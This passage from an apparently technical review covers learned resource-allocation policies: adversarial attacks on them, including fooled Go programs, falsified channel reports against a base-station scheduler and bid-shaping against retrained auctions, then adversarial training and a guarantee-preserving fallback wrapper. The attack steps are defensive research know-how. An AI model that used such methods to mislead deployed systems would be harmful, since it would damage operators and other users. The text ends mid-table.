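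By the same calculation, a policy with 20 inputs is much harder to mislead with tiny changes. But an allocation policy that reads 12 past measurements for each ordered pair of 23 network nodes has 6,072 inputs.

Attacks on allocation systems have done less damage so far. *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services* (2026) tested BRIDGE, a learned system that allocates satellite capacity. Three attacks of this type, with a strength of 0.1, left its reward almost unchanged. The attacks could alter only the observed quality of the radio links, within a fixed limit, and the paper attributes the result mainly to these restrictions. The result does not show that BRIDGE would withstand false traffic figures.

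Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, retested three well-known learned systems, one that allocates resources to jobs, one that schedules jobs made of linked tasks, and one that decides how many copies of a service to run. They predicted beforehand that altering the systems' observations would reverse the overall result. The alterations corrupted individual decisions, but the overall result in the simulators still held. This may be because this type of attack is designed to change decisions, not to cause the largest loss. Swapping two similar jobs in a schedule, for example, hardly changes the average waiting time.

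Many of the comparisons were with weak rules, so Khilji and his co-authors do not conclude that the learned systems are robust. For the system that chooses the number of copies, they added a stronger rule similar to the standard one in Kubernetes, the most widely used software for this job. The stronger rule cost less than the learned system under both altered observations and normal conditions.

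### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

An attacker can often influence a policy's observations only by acting in the same environment. For instance, a trader can send orders that a rival's program will see, but the trader cannot change a third party's orders. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of attack in games between two simulated robots.

They froze a trained policy, the victim, and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. Because the victim no longer changes, it is part of the opponent's environment, and a standard training algorithm can search for its weaknesses. This requires access only to the victim's actions, not its parameters. An allocation policy that an operator tests once and then leaves unchanged would be open to the same attack.

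In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86% of games, although it had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner and never stood up, lying on the ground in contorted positions instead.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, but only 22% against the normal one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games.

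The attack did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims in sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where an opponent that falls over loses at once. Robots with more joints, which give the victim more numbers to observe, were easier to attack.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots in these games were not especially skilled, and stronger policies might have fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network, trained by playing against itself, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

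The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Adding a simple rule about when KataGo may end the game stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games even when it searched enough to be far stronger than any human. With ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

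The adversary lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, copied the strategy by hand, and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that used over 4,000 search steps per move.

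In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One had the program and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the network with a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defended program.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
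|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that did not use rings of stones. That adversary used only 6% as much computation as the program it beat. The other four adversaries in the table used variants of the ring attack, which a human can easily learn to avoid.

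The defences still made attacks require more computation. After nine rounds, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. A different adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program, won 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make this defence work better.

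### How far Go resembles allocation

These results are relevant to allocation because KataGo failed despite its very high average strength. Go should also have favoured the defender, because the rules limit the attacker to legal moves and KataGo had spent its whole training facing an opponent that tried to beat it. Amateurs avoid the same blunder, so the difficulty of the game does not explain it.

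However, allocation differs from Go in several ways that make an attack harder or less harmful:

- A Go opponent makes half of all moves, whereas one advertiser may supply a tiny share of the bids in an exchange.
- One blunder can lose an entire game of Go. An allocator that wastes one advertising slot usually loses only the value of that slot, unless capacity is scarce and the loss blocks later requests.
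- A Go opponent wins exactly when the program loses, but few customers gain from every loss that an operator suffers.
- Practice games against a copy of KataGo cost only computation, while each trial bid in a live auction may cost money.

Other differences favour the attacker. In Go, the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, whereas an allocation policy relies on reports that others can falsify and usually has no information about why its environment has changed.

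### Attacks on networks, schedulers and auctions

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) brought adversarial training of this kind to networking in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*. They used reinforcement learning to generate network conditions in which protocols for video streaming and congestion control (deciding how fast each sender may transmit) perform well below what is attainable. Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) presented case studies of attacks on data-driven networking systems through their inputs in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*.

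Hand-written protocols have such weaknesses too. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) extended the work of Gilad and colleagues to the actual code of 17 congestion-control protocols in Linux. It compared each protocol with each of the other 16 under two objectives. In 448 of these 544 comparisons, its program found conditions that made the tested protocol do worse than the other. In one case, a sudden drop in delay made packets arrive out of order and triggered a bug that stopped the flow of data. The bug no longer appeared in a newer version of the code.

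For scheduling, the most detailed attack is on a mobile base station. In each time slot, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses which phones may transmit, based partly on the quality of each phone's radio channel. Le, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *FGGM*, simulated a group of users who falsify this information to reduce the data rate of everyone else. The attackers hold a copy of the policy but do not know the other users' channel quality. The attack has three steps:

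1. The copy contains the mean and standard deviation of the observations in training, which the network uses to rescale its inputs. The attackers use these to estimate the normal range of the victims' channels.
2. For any set of false reports, they calculate an upper limit on the network outputs that would let victims transmit, over that entire range. This uses the same kind of mathematics as the formal verification of networks.
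3. They adjust the false reports to push this limit down, then send the same reports throughout the attack.

A single attacker reduced a victim's data rate by up to 9.5%. When half of the users were attackers, the reduction reached 70%. A hand-written scheduler that relies on the same reports might also be vulnerable, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the damage is due to learning.

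*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) studies an attacker who jams radio signals instead. A learned policy divides a mobile network's capacity among three types of service, and a second learned policy predicts those allocations and chooses what to jam with a limited budget. The attacker mostly jammed the two services that took less of its budget to disrupt, and caused sustained violations of their service targets. The allocation policy kept learning, and recovered once the jamming stopped. Jamming destroys traffic under any allocation, so part of the loss is again not due to the policy.

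Learning during use can also give others a way to exploit a policy. *Adversarial learning for revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019) simulates a bidder who adapts its bids to a seller that keeps retraining a neural-network auction, and concludes that such auctions are vulnerable to attack.

In the one-unit sale, a buyer could profit by shaping the seller's records. Suppose a daily buyer values the unit at 95 and has been offering the 90 that the seller's rule requires, for a profit of 5 a day. She now offers 60 for 30 days, and the seller refuses each time, so she gives up 150 in profit. On those records, refusing 20 to wait for 60 has the best average, so the seller's retrained rule accepts 60. Her profit rises by 30 to 35 a day, and she recovers the 150 in five days.

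In real auctions, the seller and rival bidders may adapt at the same time. *Adversarial Constrained Bidding via Minimax Regret Optimization with Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a bidding policy usually cannot observe its rivals' bids or how the seller changes the rules. There is therefore no guarantee that conditions in use will match those in training, even if nobody intends to harm the policy.

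### Do attackers have the access and the motive?

A common reply is that outsiders cannot get the access that these attacks require. The experiments needed quite different amounts.

| Attack | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|
| Altered game images (Huang and colleagues) | The network's parameters, or a similar policy trained on the same game |
| Robot opponents (Gleave and colleagues) | Many games against the fixed policy |
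| Go adversary (Wang and colleagues) | The ability to run the network on any position |
| Go expert playing by hand (Wang and colleagues) | Records of earlier successful attacks |
| False channel reports (Le and colleagues) | A copy of the policy, and control over some users' reports |

Keeping the parameters secret therefore gives only partial protection. Huang and colleagues found that their attack grew weaker as the attacker knew less, but in most games it still did significant damage when they designed it using a policy trained with a different algorithm from the target's. They had to train that policy on the same game, and an outsider may not be able to build a good simulator of a company's private traffic. A policy that a vendor sells to many customers is more exposed, because an attacker can become a customer and practise on it.

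Whether anyone has a motive to mislead a policy depends on the market. A rival advertiser gains when a competitor's budget runs out, and a buyer gains when a pricing policy accepts too little. It is harder to see who would profit from making a warehouse pack boxes badly. Le and colleagues measured the harm to victims, but causing that harm may not be worth the cost of controlling half the phones in a cell. Operators need to know whether a participant could gain more from misleading the policy than it would cost to learn how.

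None of these studies documents an attack on a learned allocation policy in live use. The allocation experiments all ran in simulation or on test networks, and the click fraud described above targeted budgets rather than a learned policy. The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because companies have little reason to publish such incidents and a buyer who has found a pricing policy's weak spot would look like an ordinary customer. Attackers may also have had few targets, since Khilji and colleagues report that reinforcement learning is not used at scale to manage cloud services in production.

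## Training a policy against hard inputs

Adding inputs on which a policy fails to its training data usually fixes those failures, but the changed policy may fail on other inputs. Researchers have therefore tried alternating many times between searching for inputs on which the current policy does badly and training on them. The theory behind this method treats algorithm design as a game.

### A game between algorithm and input

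One player chooses an algorithm and the other chooses an instance. The first player's payoff is the ratio of the algorithm's result to the offline optimum, and the second player tries to minimize that ratio. Suppose the one-unit sale has only type A days (offers of 20, then 90) and type B days (a single offer of 20). The seller has two sensible rules and can also randomize between them.

| Seller's choice | Ratio on type A days | Ratio on type B days | Worst ratio |
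|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 20 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Wait for 90 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accept 20 with probability 0.55, otherwise wait | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A seller who accepted 20 more often than this would do worse on type A days, and one who accepted it less often would do worse on type B days. The highest ratio that the seller can guarantee over these two types is therefore 0.57. (Over all sequences of offers between 1 and 100, it was about 0.28.)

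*Yao's principle* gives the same number as an upper bound on what any seller can guarantee. Suppose the input player commits to a mix in which 55% of days are type A. Accepting 20 then averages 0.55 × 0.22 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.57, and waiting averages 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.57. A randomized seller chooses at random among such fixed rules, so it cannot average more than 0.57 on this mix either. A seller who guaranteed 0.6 on both types of day would average at least 0.6 on any mix of them, so no such seller exists.

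For any mix of instances, the best average ratio that a deterministic algorithm can reach is an upper bound on the competitive ratio of every algorithm, randomized or not. In a game with finitely many choices, the bound from the hardest mix equals the best competitive ratio that a randomized algorithm can have.

Working out the hardest mix and training a policy on it by reinforcement learning does not guarantee a robust policy. On the mix with 55% type A days, all three choices in the table have an average ratio of 0.57, so training does not favor the third, even though its worst ratio is 0.57 and those of the first two are 0.22 and 0.05. The same problem arises if the seller counts money instead of ratios. At the break-even mix of about 21% type A days, accepting and waiting both earn 20 a day on average, but waiting earns only 1 on type B days.

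Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020) compare this flaw to rock-paper-scissors in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*. Always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability, but an opponent who notices the habit can win every round.

### Training on hand-made hard distributions

In *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning on hand-designed hard distributions. They tested three problems: AdWords, the online knapsack problem (fitting valuable items into a limited capacity as they arrive) and the secretary problem (hiring the best of a series of candidates). They report that the trained networks behaved consistently with the classic optimal algorithms.

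One of the hard distributions for AdWords shows where the difficulty comes from. There are five advertisers with a budget of 5 each, and 25 ad slots. All five advertisers bid 1 for each of the first five slots, four of them bid for the next five, then three, two and one. The offline optimum is 25, which requires giving each group of slots to the advertiser who is about to drop out. An online algorithm cannot tell who that is, because the advertisers appear in random order, so it does best to spread the spending evenly:

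1. Each of the five advertisers spends 1 on the first group of slots.
2. The four who remain spend 1.25 each on the second group.
3. The three who remain spend 1.67 each on the third.
4. The last two have only 1.08 left each, so the fourth group brings in 2.17.
5. The last advertiser has nothing left for the fifth group.

On this input, which researchers call the triangular distribution, the total is 17.17, or 0.69 of the optimum. As the numbers of advertisers and slots grow, the ratio falls towards 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, the best competitive ratio for AdWords when bids are small relative to budgets.

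A greedy rule that breaks ties at random does about as well on this distribution, averaging 17.12 in tests by Zuzic and colleagues, so training on it alone could produce the greedy rule, whose competitive ratio is only 0.5. To prevent this, Kong and colleagues added a second distribution, called *thick-z*. Half of the advertisers bid on every slot in the first half of the sequence, and each of those slots also gets a bid from one advertiser who bids on little else. The greedy rule gives most of the early slots to the first group, which then has too little money left for the second half, when it is the only group bidding.

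Zuzic and colleagues argue that a network trained this way overfits to the chosen distributions. They rebuilt the general method and trained a network on a mixture of the two, and it did well on both. But on random bids, which were easy for the other algorithms, it did even worse than on hard instances, probably because random bids look nothing like its training data. With 100 slots, its revenue on the triangular distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 0.5 for the best hand-designed rule. The original networks may have behaved differently from this reconstruction, although two of the original researchers, Mehta and Sivakumar, also co-wrote the criticism.

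A more basic limitation of hand-made distributions is that the designer has to know which inputs are hard, and people usually don't know this for a new allocation problem.

### Training an adversary network alongside the policy

The method of Zuzic and colleagues, *YaoLearner*, needs no hard inputs at the start. One neural network is the policy. A second, the adversary, turns random numbers into complete instances of 25 slots and 5 advertisers, with every bid between 0 and 1. A store keeps hard instances from earlier in the training. The loop works as follows:

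1. The program fills the store with 100 random instances and gives both networks random parameters.
2. It draws 100 instances from the store, finds the one on which the policy has the lowest ratio, and adjusts the policy to raise that ratio. It does this four times.
3. It adjusts the adversary four times so that its instances lower the policy's ratio.
4. After every 100 rounds of steps 2 and 3, it takes 100 new instances from the adversary and 100 from the store, and adds the worst of the 200 to the store.
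5. It then resets the adversary to random parameters, so that the next search starts somewhere else.

In the one-unit sale, training on only the latest bad input would make the seller alternate between waiting and accepting 20. A seller who always waits does worst on type B days, so it would learn to accept 20. It would then do worst on type A days and learn to wait again. With both types of day in the store, each update improves the seller's result on whichever is currently worse. The probability of accepting 20 rises when it is below 0.55 and falls when it is above, so it settles near 0.55, which guarantees the seller 0.57. The store also gives the adversary several attempts at finding a bad input. Zuzic and colleagues found this necessary because single attempts often failed.

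During training, Zuzic and colleagues treat the policy's probabilities as fractions of a slot given to each advertiser. The ratio then changes smoothly with the parameters, so the program can follow the ratio's gradient directly instead of learning from sampled decisions, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

They compared the result with MSVV, a hand-designed rule with the best possible competitive ratio. MSVV multiplies each bid by 1 − e^(−s), where s is the share of the advertiser's budget left, and picks the advertiser with the highest product. A bid of 1 from an advertiser with 20% of its budget left counts as 0.18. It loses to a bid of 0.5 from an advertiser that has spent nothing, which counts as 0.32. The table gives the average ratio to the optimum over 100 instances.

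| Instances | YaoLearner | MSVV | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, 25 slots, 5 advertisers | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Thick-z, 25 slots, 5 advertisers | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.636 |
| Triangular, 400 slots, 20 advertisers | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Thick-z, 400 slots, 20 advertisers | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.553 |

YaoLearner came close to the optimal rule without being trained on either distribution. Its lowest ratios on the inputs its own adversary found approached 1 − 1/e. The policy also learned to favour higher bids and fuller budgets in roughly the same proportions as MSVV.

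On thick-z, YaoLearner's shortfall against MSVV grew from 0.01 to 0.04 on instances larger than those in training. The adversary produces only instances with 25 slots, so training included no search for the worst input at the larger size.

Zuzic and colleagues also tested the adversary on its own, against fixed rules with known worst cases. It found an instance on which greedy had a ratio of 0.512 (the theoretical minimum is 0.5) and one on which MSVV had a ratio of 0.640 (the minimum is about 0.632). An operator can run the same check on any program that searches for hard inputs before relying on it, although a neural network may have stranger weaknesses than these rules.

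### Typical days and bad days

Training a policy only against an adversary does not optimize it for ordinary inputs. YaoLearner therefore has an optional setting, α. With probability α, the program updates the policy on the average ratio over 100 typical instances; otherwise, it uses a bad instance from the store.

For typical instances, Zuzic and colleagues used a generator in which a few advertisers are interested in many slots and most are interested in only a few. They set the budgets so that the greedy algorithm is optimal, which makes MSVV look too conservative. The table gives average ratios on instances with five advertisers.

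| Policy | Typical instances | Thick-z instances |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on typical instances only (α = 1) | 0.989 | 0.622 |
| α = 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.687 |
| α = 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.708 |
| Trained against the adversary only (α = 0) | 0.878 | 0.714 |
| MSVV | 0.939 | 0.714 |
| Greedy | 0.993 | 0.636 |

Using a tenth of the updates for bad instances lowered performance by 0.005 on typical instances and raised it by 0.086 on thick-z. This suggests that much of the weakness of ordinary training can be removed with little loss on typical instances. Training against the adversary alone raised performance by only another 0.006 on thick-z and lowered it by 0.106 on typical instances, where it did worse than MSVV.

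However, the last column shows an average over one known hard distribution, not a worst case. Zuzic and colleagues do not report searching for the mixed policies' worst inputs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain on those inputs.

### Allocation with posted prices

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Du, Huang and Wu, 2021) applies the same idea to a cloud platform that sells identical units of capacity. Users arrive one at a time, each wanting one unit, and the platform posts a price before it knows how much the user would pay. If the user's budget covers the price, the whole budget counts as value created. An adversary network, trained to maximize the performance gap, generates the sequence of budgets in advance.

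Du and colleagues know the whole sequence of budgets in training, so they score every possible price at each step instead of using reinforcement learning, which learns only from the prices it tries. A sale's score is the user's budget minus the value of keeping that unit in stock. If the budgets are 1, 3, 3 and 3 and there are two units, selling to the first user scores 1 − 3 = −2, because the platform earns 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 3 + 3 = 6. When they trained the same network with REINFORCE on short sequences, it learned more slowly and reached worse solutions.

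Very small problems can be solved exactly, which allows a comparison with the trained networks. With seven users, three units and three possible budgets, the best achievable expected gap against the worst input is 3.279, and the trained networks came close to it. A second test limited the adversary to 25 sequences of rising budgets. The best achievable gap was 7.834, and the trained policy's largest gap was within 0.5 of that. This largest gap is a true worst case because the test covered all 25 sequences.

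Their main experiment can't be checked this way, because 100 users with ten possible budgets can form 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. In that experiment, the learned policy had a better worst ratio than four hand-designed rules at every level of supply. The ratio is inverted here, so lower is better. When capacity was scarce, the learned policy's ratio was almost half that of the hand-designed rules.

That comparison favours the learned policy. Du and colleagues tested the hand-designed rules on bad sequences constructed from the rules' known structure, but tested the learned policy on the worst sequence that its own adversary network produced. A better search might have found a worse one. They acknowledge that such methods have no formal guarantee.

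To run the policy, they saved the network's parameters throughout the last 1,000 training episodes and chose one version at random for each evaluation. Similarly, a seller in the sale could reach 0.57 by choosing one of two fixed rules at random each day. An operator who deploys only the final version may get one of the fixed rules, which has a much worse worst case than the mixture.

### Using hard inputs to prove a limit

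In *Online Matching with Stochastic Rewards*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train both players on a problem whose best competitive ratio is unknown. An exchange assigns each arriving user to one of several advertisers, and the user clicks with probability p. The advertiser pays and leaves if the user clicks, and otherwise stays available.

The adversary builds an instance one user at a time by choosing which advertisers each user can be matched with. In every round of training, it generates 1,024 instances, keeps the 30% on which the current algorithm does worst, and learns to imitate the choices that produced them.

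Zhang and colleagues then noticed two patterns in the hard instances. Users came in groups that shared the same possible advertisers, and each later group could be matched either with some of an earlier group's advertisers or with none of them. For a family of instances with these patterns, they proved that no algorithm does better than a simple rule called Balance, which picks the available advertiser with the fewest failed attempts. Balance's ratio on any instance in the family is therefore an upper limit for every algorithm.

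The smallest instance has one advertiser and 1/p users. The benchmark value is 1, and the probability of at least one click is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/p), so the limit is about 0.632 when p is small. The limit falls to 0.623 with two advertisers, 0.610 with three and 0.597 with seven. The previous best limit was 0.621.

This proof concerns the problem rather than the policy, so a tester who sees a ratio of 0.597 on such instances has not found a defect. In experiments, the learned policy beat Balance, with an average ratio of 0.635 against 0.615 on hard instances with six advertisers and equal click probabilities. But Zhang and colleagues could not work out what rule the policy follows, so they could not prove any lower limit on its performance.

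### Robust training and randomized environments

An adversary that can choose any instance may make a policy needlessly cautious. *Robust reinforcement learning* limits the adversary to a set U of possible models of the environment, and looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set:

maximize over θ the smallest value of E_P[R(θ, I)] for P in U

As before, θ stands for the policy's parameters and R for the total reward. If U contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. If U contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same instance, the objective is the worst-case reward over all instances. In *distributionally robust* reinforcement learning, U contains all distributions within some distance of the training distribution.

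The robust policy depends on the choice of U, because training maximizes the lowest average over U rather than the lowest earnings on a single day. In the sale, suppose the seller trains for any share of type A days from 50% to 100%. Waiting for 90 then earns an average of at least 45.50 a day, and accepting 20 earns 20, so the robust seller still waits and earns only 1 on type B days. If the share may fall to 10%, waiting averages only 9.90 at worst, so the robust seller accepts 20.

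The measure of distance also matters. If U limits how much more likely each type of day may become, it cannot include a type that was absent from training, such as a day with offers of 20 and 89. If U instead limits how far the offers may move, it can include that day, which is very close to an ordinary type A day. A seller who trains for changes of up to 1 in each offer will choose a reservation price of 89 or less, and so will not refuse the 89.

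*Randomized training environments*, which roboticists often call domain randomization, are simpler. For each instance, the training program draws conditions such as the volume of requests or the general price level at random from chosen ranges. If it multiplies all of a day's offers by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the second offer on type A days lies between 81 and 99, so training moves the seller's reservation price from 90 to somewhere between 22 and 81. The seller then no longer fails when offers fall by 1%. But if offers fall by 15%, a seller with a reservation price of 81 refuses 76.50 and earns 1.

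Training on randomized environments still maximizes an average. If a harmful condition is rare within the chosen ranges, the policy can do badly in it to raise the average, as the original seller did on type B days. Robust training avoids this problem inside U only if it finds the worst member of U for each policy. Adversarial training is often used in place of that search. Zhang and colleagues trace their approach to Pinto and co-authors, who in 2017 trained an agent together with an adversary that tries to destabilize it. Later work used several adversaries at once, because a policy can become too specialized against a single one.

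### Showing failing inputs to a language model

More recently, researchers have applied the idea to programs written by language models. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) modified FunSearch, the evolutionary method behind some of the bin-packing rules described earlier. Their system, Robusta, does not use reinforcement learning, and they tested it on demand pinning, the offline traffic-routing rule.

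Robusta uses the search tool MetaOpt to find demands that demand pinning handles badly, and groups them into regions. A language model receives examples from a region, along with the differences between demand pinning's decisions and the optimal ones, and suggests improvements. It then writes new programs based on them, and Robusta keeps those that reduce the worst gap. In one region, where a few large demands share busy links with many small ones, the new program routes the large demands first, the opposite of what demand pinning does.

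Karimi and colleagues tested the programs on 1,500 bad inputs that the language model had not seen. The table gives each gap as a percentage of demand pinning's worst gap.

| Method | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, scored on random inputs | 14% | 2.07% |
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The improvement is large, but the bad inputs all came from a search against demand pinning. MetaOpt would need mathematical models of the new programs to search them for failures, and the language model could not supply these. The result therefore shows that Robusta's programs avoid demand pinning's failures, but gives little evidence of what their own worst failures are. MetaEase, which works from source code, might make it possible to search for those.

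The result also weakened on a larger network. On a 196-node network, demand pinning's worst shortfall was 46%, and a program designed on a smaller network reduced it only to 27%.

Robusta's use of a separate program for each region would be hard to transfer to online problems. An operator can run all of the programs on the same demands and use the best result, but an online policy has to commit to decisions before it is clear what kind of sequence is arriving.

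### What the inner search can miss

All these methods improved the worst results their developers measured. But a training loop measures only the empirical worst ratio on inputs its own search finds. Training can even widen the gap between this figure and the competitive ratio, because it removes the failures the search finds easily and leaves the rest.

The seller who accepts 20 with probability 0.55 has a ratio of 0.57 on both types of day in the store. Suppose this seller, after rejecting 20, waits for exactly 90. On a day with offers of 20 and 89, the expected ratio is 0.55 × 20/89 + 0.45 × 1/89, or about 0.13. If the adversary never produced such a day, the measured ratio would still be 0.57.

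The Go experiments described earlier suggest that this problem occurs in practice, because new adversaries still often beat a version of KataGo that had already trained against an earlier one. Nobody seems to have published an equally determined attack on an allocation policy trained this way, so the AdWords and pricing policies have been tested much less severely. An operator who uses adversarial training should keep at least one different search method out of training and use it to test the finished policy.

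The loop's result becomes a guarantee only if the search covers every allowed input. Du and colleagues did this for 25 sequences. In ski rental, a rescaled instance consists of two numbers, the price of skis and the length of the trip. Zuzic and colleagues searched trip lengths on a fine grid for sampled prices and found that the learned policy's cost ratio was about 1.59 (lower is better, and the best possible is 1.582). This is not quite a proof, because the policy could do worse between grid points or at unsampled prices. AdWords with 25 slots and 5 advertisers has 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, instances even if every bid is either 0 or 1, which is too many to search exhaustively.

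## Adding a guarantee with a fallback algorithm

Adversarial training can improve a policy's worst known results, but it rarely provides a guarantee for inputs that the search missed. An operator can get one by adding a wrapper, a small program that simulates an expert algorithm alongside the policy and overrides the policy whenever following it could push performance below a promised minimum. That minimum then holds on every allowed instance, however bad the policy is.

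Li and colleagues designed such a wrapper, LOMAR, for edge-weighted matching, the problem of assigning page views to advertisers. The operator chooses an expert algorithm and a fraction ρ between 0 and 1. LOMAR then earns at least ρ times the expert's reward on every instance.

### Why comparing running totals is not enough

A simple wrapper follows the policy as long as the total earned so far is at least ρ times the expert's total. This test can fail because it ignores how much capacity the wrapper and the expert each have left.

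Suppose an advertiser has room for one view, no view is worth more than 10, and ρ is 0.5. A view worth 4 arrives. The expert declines it and the policy accepts it. The naive test allows this because the policy's total of 4 is more than half of the expert's total of 0. Then a view worth 10 arrives and the expert takes it. The policy has no room left, so its total stays at 4, below the guaranteed 5.

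LOMAR therefore adds a reserve to the expert's total. The reserve is the most that the expert could still earn from room that the policy has used and the expert has not. LOMAR follows the policy's decision only if

reward including this decision ≥ ρ × (expert's reward so far + reserve)

For each advertiser, the reserve is how many more views the policy would have assigned to it than the expert, times the highest possible value of a view. An advertiser adds nothing to the reserve if the policy has used no more of that advertiser's capacity than the expert has.

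In the example, accepting the view worth 4 would put the policy one view ahead of the expert, so the reserve is 10 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 5. Since 4 is less than 5, LOMAR declines the view, as the expert does. If the first view is worth 6 instead, LOMAR accepts it. If a view worth 10 follows, the expert's total rises to 10, and LOMAR's 6 is still more than half of that.

The test also limits how long a policy can wait for something better. If the expert accepts the 4 and the policy declines it, LOMAR would have a reward of 0 but need 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it overrides the policy and accepts. An operator can relax the test by subtracting a fixed allowance B from the right-hand side. With B = 2 the policy may decline the 4, but the guarantee weakens to ρ times the expert's reward minus 2.

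### Why the promise holds on every instance

LOMAR does the following at each arrival:

1. It runs the expert for one step in simulation and records the expert's match and reward.
2. It gets a decision from the policy, based on the room actually left.
3. It follows that decision if the decision passes the test.
4. Otherwise it copies the expert's decision, provided that the chosen advertiser still has room.
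5. If that advertiser is full, it skips the view.

To prove the guarantee, we show that the inequality holds after every arrival. It holds in step 3 because the test requires it. In step 4, LOMAR and the expert both earn the view's value w and the reserve stays the same, so the left-hand side rises by w and the right-hand side by ρw. Since ρw is no larger than w, the inequality still holds.

In step 5, the advertiser is full for LOMAR but not for the expert, so LOMAR is at least one view ahead for that advertiser. The reserve already includes the highest possible value for that place, so when the expert's total rises by w, the reserve falls by at least w and the right-hand side does not increase. After the last arrival, the reserve is at least 0, so LOMAR has earned at least ρ times the expert's reward.

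This argument holds regardless of the policy's quality, so it also covers a network with random parameters. How much the policy can deviate from the expert depends on how far the sequence has progressed. Suppose the expert would assign a view to one advertiser for 8, and the policy would assign it to another for 5. On the first arrival, with ρ = 0.5, following the policy would give LOMAR 5, but it would need 0.5 × (8 + 10) = 9, so it overrides the policy. If LOMAR and the expert have each already earned 30 from identical decisions, LOMAR would have 35 and need only 0.5 × (38 + 10) = 24, so it follows the policy.

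### Results on films and crowdsourcing

Li and colleagues tested LOMAR on instances from the MovieLens film ratings, with 10 films and 60 users who arrive one by one. Each film can go to only one user. The expert was the greedy rule, and B was 0. The offline optimum averaged 13.209 over 1,000 test instances.

| Method | Mean reward | Empirical worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 12.909 | 0.544 |
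| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 12.364 | 0.819 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.6 | 11.990 | 0.807 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.8 | 11.561 | 0.765 |
| Greedy | 11.000 | 0.723 |

With ρ = 0.4, LOMAR kept 71% of the learned policy's average advantage over greedy, and its worst result was better than that of either method alone. With ρ = 0.8, it kept only 29% of the advantage.

The ratios in the last column are the worst observed on a test set, not competitive ratios, and the guarantee accounts for only a small part of them. Greedy earned at least 0.723 of the optimum on every test instance, so a guarantee of 0.4 times greedy's reward implies a ratio of only 0.29. LOMAR reached 0.819 because the policy and greedy happened to do badly on different instances. The worst ratio falls as ρ rises, even though the guarantee gets stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that a few hard test instances are responsible.

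An operator who needs the guarantee only on average could choose at random before each sequence, running greedy with probability ρ and the policy otherwise. The expected reward is then at least ρ times greedy's on every instance. With ρ = 0.4, the mean on this test set would be 0.4 × 11.000 + 0.6 × 12.909 = 12.145, somewhat below LOMAR's. More seriously, nothing limits the loss on sequences given to the policy. The method also fails when the aim is to minimize cost because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, if following a prediction can lead to an arbitrarily high cost, so can any mixture that sometimes follows it.

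In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the gMission dataset to test policies that assign crowdsourcing tasks to workers. The policies were trained on instances with 10 workers and 60 tasks, then tested on new instances of that size and on larger ones with 100 workers and 100 tasks.

| Method | Mean, same size | Worst ratio, same size | Mean, larger | Worst ratio, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
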